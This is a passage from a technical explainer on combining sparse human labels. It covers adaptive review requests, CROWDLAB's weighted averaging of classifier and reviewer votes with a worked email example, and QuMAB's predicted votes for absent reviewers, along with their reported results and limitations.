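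Liu and Wang also combine the estimator with adaptive requests. If the imitations favour one label by a wide enough margin, the company accepts it without asking anybody. Otherwise it asks people, preferring those whose answers are likely to be most informative. On several datasets, they report that 0.1 reviews per item give nearly the same accuracy as everybody's labels. However, in the experiments on six standard datasets, the workers were simulated by trained models, which may be easier to imitate than people. Accepting a label without asking anyone also sets every hᵢ to zero for that item, which removes the protection against bad imitations. The company could keep some protection by sending a random sample of these items to reviewers anyway.

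### Using a classifier as one more opinion

Imitating each person takes many labels from that person. CROWDLAB needs only one ordinary classifier, which makes it more practical for a large pool. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, average the classifier's probabilities with the reviewers' votes:

P(label) = (w_C × p_C + Σ wⱼ × pⱼ) / (w_C + Σ wⱼ),

where p_C is the classifier's probability for the label, pⱼ is the probability implied by reviewer j's vote, and the w's are weights. The calculation has four steps:

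1. On items with at least two reviewers, find how often a typical reviewer matches the majority label. A vote gives its label this probability and divides the rest evenly among the other labels.
2. Find the error rate of always guessing the most common label, as a baseline.
3. Give each reviewer a weight of 1 minus their rate of disagreement with other reviewers divided by that baseline.
4. Give the classifier a weight of 1 minus its own error rate divided by the baseline, then multiply by the square root of the average number of reviews per item.

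Suppose the baseline error rate is 50%, the classifier's is 10%, and each email has two reviews on average. The classifier's weight is 0.8 × √2 = 1.13. A reviewer who disagrees with colleagues 20% of the time has a weight of 0.6. Suppose this reviewer is the only one to review an email and labels it "complaint", while the classifier gives "complaint" a probability of 0.3. If a typical vote counts as 0.85, the combined probability is 0.49. A second, equally reliable vote for "complaint" would raise it to 0.58.

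Goh and colleagues found that CROWDLAB estimated labels and their reliability better than Dawid–Skene and GLAD on image data labelled by people. CROWDLAB averages probabilities instead of multiplying them, so five unanimous votes can't raise its estimate above 0.85 unless the classifier is more confident than that. Averaging guards against overconfidence from shared errors, but it understates the evidence from independent reviewers.

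The classifier has to predict each item's label without having trained on that label. Goh and colleagues ensure this by training several copies of the classifier on different parts of the data. In the email system, reviewers should also label the emails that get multiple reviews without seeing the classifier's suggestion. Otherwise, their agreement with the suggestion raises the classifier's measured accuracy and its weight.

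### Filling in the missing votes

*QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) goes further than CROWDLAB by predicting a separate vote for every absent reviewer. It trains a single neural network with a small adjustable component for each reviewer. These components share information, so predictions for a reviewer with few labels can benefit from the labels of similar reviewers. A majority vote then counts real and predicted answers equally.

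Zhang and colleagues tested this on two datasets. In STREET, ten people rated 4,300 city photographs for five qualities, such as safety and liveliness. In AMER, 13 people labelled emotions in 5,207 video clips, but most of them saw only about a fifth of the clips, so each clip has about five labels. The researchers hid some labels at random and measured how often the result matched the majority of all the original labels. The STREET figures are averages over the five qualities:

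| Labels hidden | STREET, remaining votes only | STREET, with predicted votes | AMER, remaining votes only | AMER, with predicted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The improvement is larger on AMER, where hiding 40% of the labels leaves about three per clip. On STREET, six of ten labels remain, which is not very sparse. The AMER score with predictions rises from 0.89 to 0.92 when more labels are hidden, so small differences in this table are probably due to chance. The scores also measure agreement with a panel that includes the remaining votes, rather than accuracy.

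In this test, the network had learned from the complete training set, and only the test labels were missing. A company with sparse feedback would have gaps in its training data too. In a separate experiment, when Zhang and colleagues removed 40% of the annotations, the network's accuracy at predicting individual answers on AMER fell from 0.84 to 0.66.

Counting predictions as votes suits a stable team whose members have each labelled thousands of items. But QuMAB has no correction like Liu and Wang's, so if the network wrongly predicts how the HR team would label payroll emails, it adds the same wrong votes to every payroll email. Hiding labels at random doesn't test for this, because each annotator's remaining labels still cover every kind of item.
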